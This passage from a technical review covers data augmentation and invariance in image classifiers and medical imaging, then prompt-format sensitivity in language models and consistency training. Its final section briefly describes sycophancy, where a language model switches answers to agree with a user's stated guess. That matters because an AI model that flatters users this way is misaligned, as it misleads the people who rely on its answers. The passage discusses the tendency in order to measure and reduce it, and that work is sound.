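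Every specialised method made more errors on the new set. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of an image, lost nearly all its advantage. ANT, which adds noise designed to mislead the network, lost more than half. The broader methods kept more than half of their improvement. These were AutoAugment and AugMix, which combine many different transformations, and DeepAugment, which disturbs the internal representation of an image. The shares for ANT and both versions of DeepAugment are approximate because other researchers trained those networks with different settings.

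Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation. The changes in these networks' error rates on the new corruptions ranged from −3.4 to +1.1 points, so the new corruptions were not simply harder.

Averages don't show the large differences between corruptions, and learning to tolerate one change can make a network more sensitive to another. On the CIFAR-10 version of the new set, a network trained with standard augmentation had an error rate of 42.9% both on blue noise and on a corruption that imitates the colour fringes of a poor lens. Training with Patch Gaussian cut the error on blue noise to 9.0% but raised the error on colour fringes to 59.5%.

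The blue-noise result also qualifies the finding of Geirhos and colleagues, since here training on one kind of noise did make a network more robust to another. But on ImageNet, the same method reduced the error on blue noise only from 68.6% to 60.3%. Whether robustness carries over between noise types seems to depend on the images, the exact noise and the training method, and is hard to predict from how the noise looks.

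A developer who does not know how a new scanner will change the images has good reason to augment broadly. Mintun and colleagues restricted AugMix to a fixed set of transformations. Choosing those closest to the test corruptions improved accuracy by only about 1 point over ordinary AugMix, while choosing the most distant ones reduced it by about 5. Including many irrelevant transformations therefore does little harm as long as some relevant ones remain. They also advise holding back some dissimilar transformations for a final test, just as developers hold back test images.

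Later researchers have also tested on the dissimilar corruptions. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compares five augmentation methods on both sets of corruptions, adversarial attacks and images from other visual domains. Every method that sometimes produced images close to the originals improved overall robustness. StyleAug, which produces no such images, brought no gain. Similarly, the digit network trained on a zoom range without the neutral value failed on unaltered digits. Stylized-ImageNet, which also changes the style of images, helped somewhat in the earlier comparison, perhaps because training there included ordinary images too.

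*Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) also uses both sets of corruptions, and it tests a pretrained vision transformer as well. But once developers routinely choose methods by their scores on the dissimilar set, that set will no longer measure robustness to unfamiliar changes. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes augmentation as a dominant approach to corruption robustness. Its analysis of a network under noise and fog found that robust features became scarcer in deeper layers, so the network's decision may still change even when its early layers tolerate the corruption.

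### From one dataset to another

The images may change even when the transformation stays the same. Moskalev and colleagues found that their digit network trained with augmentation was about as accurate as the one with built-in invariance, but apparently used separate features for each orientation. In a map of the augmented network's last hidden layer, different orientations of the same digit could lie far apart and still be within the region for the correct class.

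To see whether this matters on unfamiliar images, Moskalev and colleagues gradually blended the digits with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing:

D(β) = (1 − β) · digits + β · clothing

The images are blends of digits and clothing, ranging from pure digits at β = 0 to pure clothing at β = 1. For each blend, Moskalev and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much rotating the image or shifting it sideways changed the predicted probabilities. In the network trained with augmentation, this change grew rapidly when even a little clothing was mixed in. It necessarily stayed at zero in the network with built-in invariance.

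The network with built-in invariance also kept a larger share of its original accuracy. But accuracy is hard to interpret in this test because no digit is the correct label for a picture of a coat, so the change in predictions under rotation is more informative.

Blending may have partly exposed a sensitivity that was already there, so the rapid rise does not necessarily mean that the network's internal computation became much less invariant. The augmented network had a large logit error even on ordinary rotated digits. On a clear digit, a network can be so confident that large changes in its logits barely affect the probabilities. Suppose there are two classes and rotation changes the logits from (20, 0) to (12, 0). The preferred class has a probability of nearly 1 both times, and the divergence is about 0.000006. If the logits for a blended image change by the same amount, from (4, 0) to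 (−4, 0), the prediction flips and the divergence is 3.9. The flipped predictions are a failure for the user whether or not the sensitivity is new.

Kvinge and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained ten convolutional networks on randomly rotated digits and ten networks with built-in equivariance to rotations of 45 degrees, and compared them with untrained networks. The test images included digits with six levels of noise, blurred digits, digits with inverted brightness, handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection and grey-scale photographs. A circular mask hid the corners of each image so that the edges of a rotated square would not reveal the rotation.

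One of the two places they measured invariance was the layer before the final classification. There they took the average distance between the features of each rotated image and the mean over all its rotations, then divided it by the average distance between different images. By this measure, the augmented networks were much more invariant on the unfamiliar data than the untrained ones, and only a little less invariant than the equivariant ones. So rotation-invariant features learned from digits carried over to some extent.

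The order changed at the output, where the untrained networks were the most invariant, followed by the equivariant networks and then the augmented ones. Kvinge and colleagues describe the carry-over as mild and warn that apparent invariance on very different images may be insensitivity. They suggest that equivariant architectures may be safer if invariance is critical and unfamiliar data are likely.

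They also trained four architectures to classify ships in overhead images, once from random weights and once from weights pretrained on ImageNet, where most objects are upright. The pretrained networks were slightly more accurate, but their features were less invariant to rotation, though the results at the output were less clear. Sensitivity to rotation learned from one dataset can thus persist through training on another, even if the new images have no preferred orientation.

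Duan and Montúfar tested an extreme change of data. They trained networks with two layers on small digit images turned by every multiple of 90 degrees, then compared the networks' invariance on new digits and on 5,000 images of pure random noise. Their error measure is

ε(f, x) = E_g[(1 − f(gx) / f̄(x))²]

where f(gx) is the output for the image after rotation g and f̄(x) is the mean output over all four rotations. For instance, outputs of 0.9 and 1.1 have a mean of 1 and give an error of 0.01. Outputs of 9 and 11 give the same error, because the measure concerns relative change.

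The median error did not increase significantly from digits to noise, and Duan and Montúfar consider the learned invariance fairly robust. The invariance was stronger in networks with a narrow middle layer and after training on 5,000 digits instead of 1,000. However, the median could be close to zero even if 40% of the images had very large errors. The relative error also becomes unstable when the mean output is near zero, which is likely here because the correct output for a digit is 1 for one class and 0 for all the others.

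### Why the experiments disagree

The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| | Moskalev and colleagues | Kvinge and colleagues | Duan and Montúfar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Five layers, not convolutional | Six convolutional blocks | Two layers, not convolutional |
| Rotations | 90-degree steps | 45-degree steps | 90-degree steps |
| Unfamiliar images | Digits blended with clothing | Altered digits, other characters, photographs | Random noise |
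| Error measure | Change in probabilities | Change in features, normalised; change in probabilities | Change in output, relative to its mean |
| Carry-over with augmentation | Poor | Mild | Good |

The loss function also differed. As Duan and Montúfar point out, Moskalev and colleagues trained classifiers with cross-entropy loss, whereas Duan and Montúfar used squared loss in their test. Cross-entropy keeps decreasing as a network makes the right class more probable, so the logits can grow large and differ widely between orientations with almost no effect on the loss. Squared loss is lowest when the output matches the same target, 0 or 1, in every orientation, and any departure from that target increases it. This difference alone could make the learned invariance more exact with squared loss. The theorem that full augmentation and built-in invariance have the same optimum applies only to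 squared loss and linear networks.

Model size may also matter. Moskalev and colleagues' network had about 230,000 adjustable weights and was trained on 10,000 images. Duan and Montúfar used far smaller networks and found that more weights made invariance harder to learn. A larger network has more ways to fit each orientation separately, and fewer of these will also work on new images.

Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. An error that is not normalised can change even when the model's behaviour does not. Kvinge and colleagues give the example of multiplying all the features by a constant and dividing the final layer's weights by the same constant. The predictions stay the same, but the raw distance between the features of rotated images is multiplied by that constant. Dividing by the typical distance between different images removes this effect, but a network can then score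 better by moving different images further apart as well as by moving rotated copies closer together.

Studies that used similar measures agree more closely. Moskalev et al. and Kvinge et al. both calculated divergences between output probabilities without normalising them, and both found augmented networks less invariant on unfamiliar data than networks with built-in symmetry. The results favourable to augmentation came from measuring normalised features and relative changes in output.

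It is therefore unclear whether architecture, loss, network size, type of data or choice of measure is mainly responsible for the conflict. An experiment could settle much of this by training the same networks with both losses and applying all the measures to all the unfamiliar images. It would also need a task with correct answers on the new data. Random noise belongs to no digit class, so a test on noise can show that outputs are stable but not that they are useful.

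### Invariance through a weaker response to everything

Moskalev and colleagues also trained networks with an added penalty on the logit error:

total loss = task loss + ν · ½‖f(x) − f(gx)‖²

The penalty's strength, ν, was increased until the saliency maps agreed well across orientations (0.95). The resulting networks had no built-in symmetry, yet they stayed nearly invariant as clothing replaced the digits in the blended images. Their accuracy on ordinary digits was lower than with augmentation alone, at 87.9% instead of 94.0% for rotations and 93.1% instead of 96.2% for shifts. On the blended images, the penalised network kept more of its accuracy than the augmented one for shifts but not for rotations.

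To explain the loss of accuracy, Moskalev and colleagues analysed a linear network, f(x) = Wx, with one image and one transformation G. Let ε = x − Gx be the change that the transformation makes to the image. The penalty is then ½‖Wε‖². If training reduces only this penalty, in very small steps, the weights follow

dW/dt = −W εεᵀ

with the solution

W(t) = W(0) exp(−εεᵀt)

The response to ε shrinks by a factor of exp(−‖ε‖²t), and the response to any change perpendicular to ε stays the same. The largest singular value of W, which is the most the network can amplify any change in its input, therefore cannot increase. Networks usually start training with small weights, so this puts a low upper limit on their sensitivity.

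The proof is too narrow to establish Moskalev and colleagues' conclusion that a network becomes invariant to one transformation by responding less to all changes. In the two-pixel model from the theory section, with starting weights of 1 and 0.6, the penalty would bring both weights to 0.8, lowering the largest singular value only from 1.17 to 1.13. Swapping the pixels would no longer change the output, but the response to overall brightness would stay the same. The proof also leaves out the task loss, which can increase the weights again.

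The evidence for a general loss of sensitivity comes from experiments by Moskalev and colleagues. They calculated the largest singular value of a nonlinear network's Jacobian, the matrix of the output's responses to small changes in each input. For both rotations and shifts, this value was considerably lower in the penalised networks than in networks trained with augmentation alone. This held for three versions of the penalty, one of which divided the logit error by the size of the logits, so that shrinking all the outputs would not by itself reduce the penalty. They compare the effect to strong weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Smaller logits could still account for part of the drop, since the Jacobian of the logits shrinks with them.

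A flat sensitivity curve can be a bad sign, because a heart network that barely reacts to tilt may also react less to a thickened heart wall. An analyst can check whether accuracy on unaltered scans has fallen and whether the output still changes when the anatomy does.

### Tolerance on a new source's images

Premise 3 of the argument for reuse is that tolerance measured on the available images carries over to images from the new source. These experiments don't support assuming this in general. A network can classify every rotated training digit correctly and still change its answer when someone rotates a slightly different image. In other cases, the tolerance does carry over.

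The data in these tests differ greatly from medical data. Robustness should carry over more easily between heart scans from two hospitals, which resemble each other far more than digits resemble coats or random noise. The cerebellum networks are an encouraging example, because augmenting scans from Essen improved results on both outside collections. However, a medical network is usually much larger than the digit networks and may have far fewer training patients, and Duan and Montúfar found invariance harder to learn under those conditions.

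Built-in invariance avoids the problem for transformations that the architecture covers exactly, such as quarter turns, but it is only approximate for other angles. Kvinge and colleagues saw equivariance decline through the layers of their equivariant networks and suspect that interpolation errors accumulate there. Even exact invariance guarantees only that the model gives the same answer for every orientation of a scan, and that answer may be wrong if the patient's heart looks unlike those in the training data.

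The hospital should therefore repeat the sensitivity analysis on some of its own scans rather than rely on a curve from British volunteers. It should include patients with unusual anatomy, for whom the old curve is least likely to hold. It should also test each kind of change it expects from the new scanner, because a model that tolerates a wide range of rotations has not been shown to tolerate noise, and a model that tolerates one type of noise may not tolerate another.

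## When invariance does harm

Sensitivity is neither good nor bad in itself. A model should ignore a change that leaves the right answer as it was, and respond to one that alters it. Augmentation that keeps the old label teaches a model to ignore the change, so it suits only transformations that preserve the label. In classification, if y(x) is the correct label for an image x, this means that

y(T(x, θ)) = y(x)

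for every image and every θ in the augmentation range.

*The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, 2022) proves that if an augmentation changes the true label of some images but keeps their old labels, a network that fits the augmented training data perfectly cannot match the true labels. Such a network returns the old, incorrect labels for those transformed images.

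### Three transformations that can change the answer

Rotating a 6 by 30 degrees leaves it recognisable, but rotating it by 180 degrees makes it a 9. Suppose that training rotates each digit by 180 degrees with a probability of 50% and keeps its label. If 6s and 9s are equally common, half of the images that look like a 6 are labelled 6 and the other half are labelled 9, so the network can only guess between them. If all ten digits are equally common and the network makes no other errors, its accuracy on upright digits falls to 90%. The conflict is weaker in real handwriting, because many 9s have a straight tail and few 6s do.

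If augmentation turns only 10% of the training digits upside down, 90% of the images that look like a 6 are still labeled 6. The network then gives the right answer with less confidence, so an accuracy test on upright digits would not reveal the mistake.

Mirroring scans did no obvious harm to the cerebellum networks, which outline a single, nearly symmetrical structure. It is riskier for a network that must tell the left hippocampus from the right. A mirrored brain looks much like an ordinary one, but the mask labelled "left" now lies where the right hippocampus belongs. Developers can fix this by swapping the two labels whenever they mirror a scan. A mirrored X-ray of a normal chest looks like a case of dextrocardia, a rare condition in which the heart lies on the right. Keeping the label "normal" on the mirrored image would train a network to miss the condition.

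**A change in brightness can itself be the sign of disease.** Computed tomography (CT) measures tissue on a fixed scale on which water is 0 and air is −1000. A healthy liver measures roughly 55 and a fatty one often less than 40. If training shifts each scan's brightness by up to 30 units in either direction, a healthy liver at 55 can appear anywhere from 25 to 85, and a fatty one at 35 anywhere from 5 to 65. The value alone then no longer separates them well. The network could still compare the liver with the spleen, which shifts by the same amount, but not if the developer has cropped the images to the liver. The same augmentation does much less harm in MR imaging, where brightness usually has no fixed unit.

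### Affinity and diversity

Developers have justified augmentation in two ways that pull in different directions. One is that altered images should resemble real data, and the other is that they should be varied. Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, turned each idea into a measurement. For affinity, they train a model m on unaltered images and compare its accuracy on the validation images before and after augmentation:

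affinity = accuracy(m, augmented validation set) − accuracy(m, original validation set)

Affinity summarizes a sensitivity curve as the average accuracy over the augmentation range minus the accuracy at the neutral value. If a model scores 90% on original images and 72% on rotated ones, rotation has an affinity of −18 points. Diversity is the final training loss of a model trained with the augmentation, and it is higher when the augmented images are harder to fit.

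Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet, most of them single transformations. Neither affinity nor diversity predicted accuracy by itself, but when one was held fixed, accuracy generally rose with the other. Several of the best augmentations on CIFAR-10 had an affinity below −15 points but raised test accuracy more than 2 points above the unaugmented model's 89.7%. One rotated half of the images by 45 degrees, and another erased a 16-by-16-pixel square. So a steep sensitivity curve in an unaugmented model is not a reason to avoid a transformation in training.

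Augmentation helped because it supplied new images. When the program altered each training image once and then reused that version, almost every augmentation lowered accuracy. Turning every training image upside down cut test accuracy by almost 50%, but a model trained that way for only the first third of training ended up more accurate than one trained without augmentation.

Neither affinity nor diversity shows whether a transformation preserves the label. Turning a 6 upside down lowers affinity because the model predicts "9" while the label is still "6", but turning a 4 on its side lowers it only because the model was not trained on 4s in that position. Contradictory labels also raise diversity, since no model can fit them. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues note that maximising training loss alone would favour augmentations that erase all the information in the images. The two measures are useful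 for choosing among transformations that a developer already has reason to think are harmless.

### Classes that lose while the average rises

An augmentation may preserve the label for most classes but not for a few. The standard crop in image classification keeps a random part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. Balestriero and colleagues trained 20 ImageNet classifiers at each of several lower limits on crop size. Stronger cropping raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on "academic gown" from 62% to 40% and on "barn spider" from 68% to 46%.

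They then tested, class by class, whether cropping had raised accuracy. They rejected the hypothesis that it had for 4.5% of the 1,000 classes at the 95% confidence level, and for 2.6% at the 99% level. A thousand tests at the 95% level can produce up to about 50 rejections by chance, so the 99% result is better evidence. The share also varied by architecture. At the 95% level, it was 1.0% for a vision transformer and 0.1% for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network.

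The damage can persist when a network is reused for a new task. Balestriero and colleagues froze their ImageNet networks and trained only a final linear layer on iNaturalist, a wildlife photo dataset with 10,000 classes. For one class, accuracy dropped from 70% to 30% when the original ImageNet training included random crops. This is an extreme case picked from thousands of classes, but it matters to anyone who chooses a pretrained network by its average score.

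In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) found that much of the reported harm came from the labels. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, even if it shows two objects or fits two classes. They rescored the networks with labels that list every acceptable answer. For the 50 classes that had lost the most, the average drop shrank from 5 points to 1. On "barn spider", the strongest cropping now gave the best accuracy. However, 37 classes still lost more than 4 points, compared with 83 under the original labels.

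The confusions behind the largest losses fell into four kinds. About 53% were between similar objects, such as a frying pan and a wok, and 21% were between objects that often appear together, such as an academic gown and a mortarboard. Another 16% were between classes with practically the same meaning, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and hardly count as mistakes. The remaining 10%, probably the most serious, were between unrelated things, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

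Cropping causes class confusions because it makes images of one class look like images of another. A small crop of a car may show only a wheel, but its label is still "car". Suppose that 60 of every 100 training images showing only a wheel are crops of cars, and the other 40 come from the class "wheel". The network should then predict "car" for any image showing only a wheel.

This explains why the classes that lost accuracy still declined when Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping them but continued to crop the others. Leaving the wheel photographs whole does not remove the 60 misleading crops of cars. Kirichenko and colleagues instead weakened the cropping for classes that had more false positives (images the network wrongly assigned to them). For each of these classes, they chose the crop limit that gave the fewest false positives and missed images combined. The table gives percentage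 accuracy under the original labels.

| Cropping in training | All classes | 50 most affected | Other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, down to 8% of the image | 76.8 | 53.9 | 78.0 |
| Mild, down to 60% | 74.7 | 59.1 | 75.5 |
| None for the classes that lose | 76.1 | 43.0 | 77.9 |
| Weaker for 50 classes that attract errors | 76.7 | 56.3 | 77.8 |

The remedy recovered a little under half of the accuracy difference between strong and mild cropping on the affected classes, with almost no loss in average accuracy. It requires first training networks at several cropping strengths to find out which classes the misclassified images are assigned to.

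Other forms of augmentation also affect classes unequally. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends the analysis to methods that combine two training images into one, and proposes a way to choose the least biased method. Lost labels do not explain all the harm, because Balestriero and colleagues saw similar differences between classes with weight decay, which does not alter the images. In a related case, the cerebellum network did worse on its home hospital's scans after training with added rotations, so performance fell for a whole data source rather than a class.

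### More sensitivity to texture

Accuracy by class shows where a network's answers got worse, but not which features the network relies on. In *MODELDIFF*, Shah, Park and colleagues (2022) looked for features that matter to networks trained one way but not another. They compared classifiers of animal photographs trained with and without random crops and horizontal flips. These augmentations raised average accuracy from 81% to 89%.

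Their method has four steps:

1. Train many networks of each kind on random subsets of the training data. For each test image, fit a linear model that estimates how much every training image influences the result.
2. Subtract from the augmented networks' influences the part that the unaugmented networks share.
3. Find the main patterns in what is left, and collect the test images that fit each pattern best.
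4. Look for a feature that these images have in common, add it to other photographs, and measure how the predictions of both kinds of network change.

One group of images showed spiders on webs, and another showed salamanders with yellow and black spots. Shah and colleagues laid a faint web pattern over whole photographs. The average confidence in "spider" rose by 11 percentage points in networks trained with augmentation and by 1 point in those trained without it. (Elsewhere, the paper gives the 11-point figure as 13 or 15.) A pattern of yellow dots raised confidence in "salamander" by 14 points with augmentation and by 2 without it.

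Cropping is the likely cause, because a crop of a spider photograph may show only web and still be labelled "spider", but the experiment did not separate crops from flips. Training on crops should make a network less sensitive to how a photograph is framed, but here augmentation also made it more sensitive to texture. A sensitivity curve for cropping alone would not show the second effect. For a hospital, the equivalent risk is a network that recognises a disease by something that often accompanies it, such as a drainage tube on a chest X-ray.

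### Excessive invariance

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, argued that deep networks are not only too sensitive to irrelevant changes but also too invariant to many relevant ones. Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied how the two failures are connected. Let x′ be a slightly altered version of an image x that the model f classifies correctly. The failures are then:

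- **Excessive sensitivity:** y(x′) = y(x), but f(x′) ≠ f(x). The right answer stays the same and the model's answer changes.
- **Excessive invariance:** y(x′) ≠ y(x), but f(x′) = f(x). The right answer changes and the model's answer stays the same.

Making a model less sensitive to small changes in its input can make it miss changes that alter the correct label. Suppose two images differ by at most 0.3 in any pixel and have different correct labels. A model that gives the same answer for every image within 0.4 of the first in every pixel must be wrong about at least one of the two images.

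Tramèr and colleagues tried to turn handwritten digits into other digits by making small changes, then asked people to label the results. One network was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer for 87% of the test digits under any change within a set size. People still read some of the altered digits as the originals. Including those, the network agreed with the human labels for 60% of the digits altered automatically and 12% of those altered by hand. If a change covered by the guarantee turned one digit into another, the network was certain to give the wrong answer.

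Training for such guarantees is far more aggressive than ordinary augmentation, so these percentages do not apply to a heart network trained on rotated scans. That network could plausibly have a milder form of the problem, though, because the digit networks that Moskalev and colleagues trained with an invariance penalty responded more weakly in general.

An ordinary sensitivity curve cannot detect excessive invariance, because it includes only changes that the model should ignore or follow geometrically. The check requires inputs whose correct label is known to change:

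1. Choose an edit that alters the right answer, such as removing a tumour from a scan or thickening the wall of the heart.
2. Have an expert, or a reliable rule, supply the new answer for each edited image.
3. Keep only the originals that the model gets right, and record the share of edited versions for which it gives the new answer.
4. Make a harmless edit with the same tool, such as replacing one patch of healthy tissue with another, and record how often the model's answer stays the same.

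The model should score highly on both steps, because a model that always gives the same answer would still pass step 4. The harmless edit also guards against a false pass in step 3, since a model might react to traces of the editing rather than to the changed anatomy. For segmentation, the analyst can compare volumes: if thickening the heart muscle adds 20% to its volume, the predicted volume should also grow by about 20%.

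### Testing whether an augmentation is safe

In *Safe Augmentation*, Baran, Kupyn and Kravchenko (2019) proposed an automatic way to reject harmful augmentations before training the final model. A network learns its normal task while also learning to identify which of 15 transformations were applied to each image. The developer then tests it on altered and unaltered images. A transformation counts as safe if the network seldom recognises it when it is present and seldom reports it when it is absent. They reasoned that an undetectable transformation has not moved the images away from the original distribution.

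On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the procedure chose changes in contrast, brightness and gamma, plus added noise, and rejected flips and rotations. These choices are sensible for digits, but the accuracies are less convincing. The table gives per cent correct for the two classification sets and IoU for the Cityscapes street scenes.

| Training | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Cityscapes |
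|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 53.6 | 49.6 | 45.3 |
| Safe transformations only | 64.2 | 57.6 | 51.6 |
| All 15 transformations | 65.8 | 58.7 | 59.4 |
| All, then further training on all | 65.8 | 58.7 | 60.4 |
| All, then further training on safe ones | 65.9 | 58.9 | 62.1 |

Safe transformations alone did worse than the full set on all three. Using only them in the final stage of training helped, but for classification the advantage over continuing with all 15 was at most 0.2 points.

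The procedure's main weakness is that it tests whether a transformation is detectable, which is different from whether it is harmful. Blur is easy to detect but usually leaves the label intact. Mirroring a brain image is hard to detect, so the procedure could pass it as safe for a network that has to tell left from right. In a dataset of only 6s and 9s, a half turn would be almost undetectable but would make the labels wrong. A transformation can also pass because the detector is poor. The safe list for Cityscapes includes transposition, which turns the street on its side, and a competent network should detect that. Baran and colleagues also acknowledge that they test one transformation at a time. Two kinds of crop each passed, but applying both could leave too little of the image.

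Balestriero and colleagues ran a more direct test, measuring the accuracy of six pretrained classifiers on each class as images were cropped to different degrees. On average, a crop seemed to stop matching its label once less than 30% of the image remained, but some classes stayed recognisable at 8%, and accuracy on others began to fall at about 50%. The test's weakness is that a pretrained classifier may recognise a crop by the wrong object, such as a gown by its mortarboard. A medical developer could show a sample of the most strongly altered scans to an expert who does not know the original labels, and drop any augmentation setting at which the expert's answers change.

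Some harm appears only after training, so Kirichenko and colleagues advise training a second model with milder augmentation and comparing the two models' false positives and missed cases in each class. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reduces the comparison to one number, the change in the gap between the best and worst class. If class accuracies range from 70% to 95% without augmentation and from 60% to 97% with it, the gap has grown from 25 to 37 points. Because this number depends on only two classes, a class in the middle of the range can lose accuracy without changing it.

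The most recent work, *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026), tests both invariance and sensitivity to answer-changing edits in networks that solve problems on graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Graphs suit such tests because an exact algorithm can work out the right answer after any edit. A network trained on graphs of 16 points solved many graphs of 64 points perfectly, but in 53% to 66% of those cases, attaching a second graph of the same size changed answers that should have stayed the same. Part of the failure came from the larger input rather than the edit, but a network trained on graphs of 64 points still failed in 16% of cases. Medical images have no such algorithm, so an expert has to confirm which edits change the answer.

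## Language models and changes of wording, format and irrelevant cues

Two users may ask a language model the same question in different words, a developer may format it differently, or a user may add a guess that should not affect the answer. Each of these changes is a transformation of the prompt, the text that the model receives. The model is invariant to a transformation if its answer stays the same in substance, even if the wording changes. A new source may be a new group of users or an application that puts questions in its own template.

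These transformations are harder to work with than rotation. An analyst can gradually increase an angle until a model fails, but a paraphrase has no such parameter. The number of changed words is a poor substitute, because adding "not" can reverse a question, while a complete rewrite may preserve its meaning. A test therefore gives scores for a sample of prompts, but no curve or range showing how much change the model tolerates.

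A paraphrase may also change the right answer. For example, changing "Can the patient take ibuprofen?" to "Should the patient take ibuprofen?" changes the question from whether the drug is safe to whether it is advisable. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, had four language models rewrite exam questions and check one another's work. Human annotators then judged a sample and found that, on average, 97.8% of the rewrites kept the meaning but only 91.7% kept the intended answer. Some apparent sensitivity may therefore be a correct response to a changed question.

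Methods for comparing two answers can make mistakes. Liu and colleagues used a panel of three other language models to mark free-text answers, and its marks agreed with human marks about 95% of the time. For multiple-choice questions, a common shortcut is to read the model's choice from the first piece of text it produces. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* that this choice differed from the one in the full answer on up to a fifth of prompts.

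### The spread across formats

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much accuracy depends on layout alone. They wrote a set of rules that generates equivalent formats by changing punctuation, capital letters, spacing and the numbering of options. For instance, "Passage:" might become "PASSAGE -" with the rest of the text unchanged. If m(p) is the model's accuracy with format p, then over the formats tested

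spread = max m(p) − min m(p)

Running every format on every question would be slow, so their program chooses which formats to test as it goes. It keeps a probability distribution for each format's accuracy, draws one value at random from each distribution, and tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions. It then uses the result to update that format's distribution, so promising formats receive most of the tests. The program uses half of its tests to find the best format and half to find the worst. It does not need access to the model's weights.

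Across 53 tasks, each tested with ten random prompt formats, the median spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B varied by 76 points between equivalent formats. Larger models, more worked examples in the prompt and instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) did not eliminate the spread. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Testing ten formats gives a lower limit on the spread, because adding formats can widen it but never narrow it.

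No format was good or bad for every model. When one of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points in one format, it lost by at least 2 points in a different format about 14% of the time. A comparison that uses a single format can therefore rank the models wrongly.

Newer models are still sensitive to wording and format, but the size of the effect is less clear. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that found sensitivity to format fell with capability but did not disappear. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes later models as still sensitive to phrasing, the requested output format and the available tools, but gives no figures. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) reports sharp differences among four instruction-tuned models on seven tasks. Much of the variation in accuracy depended on whether a program could extract an answer from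 the output. A developer may be able to fix such failures in the software that reads the output, without changing the model.

Liu and colleagues asked each question in four formats: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank, and open-ended. GLM4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, answered 77% of the questions correctly in at least one format but only 12% in all four. So of the questions it got right in at least one format, it got 16% right in all four. For the larger GLM4-32B, this share was 29%.

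These ratios exaggerate the sensitivity. A format counts as solved if the model answers at least two of three paraphrases correctly, so random guessing solves the true-or-false version half of the time, which inflates the number of questions the model appears able to answer. Open questions are also harder because they offer no options to choose from.

A spread between average scores, on the other hand, can hide sensitivity. Suppose a model answers one question correctly only in the first phrasing and another only in the second. Both phrasings score 50% and the spread is zero, yet the phrasing determines every result. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, compared the spread for whole datasets with the spread for single examples:

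interaction fraction = 1 − (dataset spread / example spread)

For four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, a ranking of phrasings by average score would miss an average of 54% of the variation. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the figure may not hold for the largest commercial systems of 2026.

### Training on varied formats

Training on several formats is data augmentation for text. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GLM4-9B on questions in all four formats. Two versions with fewer training examples used all four formats for only 30% of the questions and multiple choice for the rest. A control used as many training examples as these two versions, all multiple choice. The table gives percentages of test questions.

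| Training | Correct in some format | Correct in all four | All four, if correct in some |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 12.1 | 15.8 |
| Multiple choice only | 81.6 | 12.1 | 14.8 |
| Four formats for a random 30% | 90.4 | 17.0 | 18.8 |
| Four formats for the most sensitive 30% | 90.2 | 17.8 | 19.7 |
| Four formats for all questions | 92.2 | 19.6 | 21.3 |

More multiple-choice training did not improve consistency, so the gain came from the variety of formats. Choosing the questions on which the original model's accuracy varied most between formats worked slightly better than choosing at random, but not with Llama-3.1-8B. Even after full training, GLM4-9B failed in at least one format on nearly four fifths of the questions it could answer in another.

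The full training included all four test formats, so the only evidence about unseen formats comes from the control, and it is discouraging. The control's accuracy rose from 47.7% to 53.2% on multiple-choice questions, but stayed at 26.6% on open questions and fell from 24.8% to 22.6% on fill-in-the-blank questions. Liu and colleagues did not test whether training on four formats helps with a fifth.

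Sadrieh trained models on several phrasings of each instruction, which raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variance between phrasings of the same question. This fits the theory of augmentation, in which a lower loss does not guarantee less variance. Adding a penalty for differences between the outputs made the models more consistent on the training data but not on the test data.

Conflict between phrasings during training may be part of the cause. For 57% of the weights in Llama3.2-1B, at least two phrasings would have changed the weight in opposite directions, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the update. If three phrasings would change a weight by +3, +2 and −1, the ordinary average is about 1.3. Sadrieh's method discards the smallest changes and averages only those with the majority sign, which gives 2.5. This method and a close variant roughly halved the variance in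 two small models. They did not resolve the conflict in Llama3.1-8B, where training adjusted only a small set of added weights. Steadier answers were not always better, since on one of the six examples Sadrieh inspected, the small Llama model ended up answering wrongly for every phrasing.

### Consistency training

The methods above need a correct answer for every training question. Consistency training uses the model's own answer instead. The developer records the model's answer to a clean prompt, adds an irrelevant cue to the prompt, and trains the model to give the same answer. The method is suited to reducing sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, because sycophancy is sensitivity to a cue that should not matter.

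Take the question of which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere, with the options (A) nitrogen and (B) oxygen.

1. The developer gives the model the plain question, and the model answers A.
2. The developer adds "I think the answer is B" to the question, and the model now answers B.
3. The training pair consists of the question with the cue as the input and the model's first answer, A, as the target.
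4. Fine-tuning on many such pairs makes the target answers more probable.

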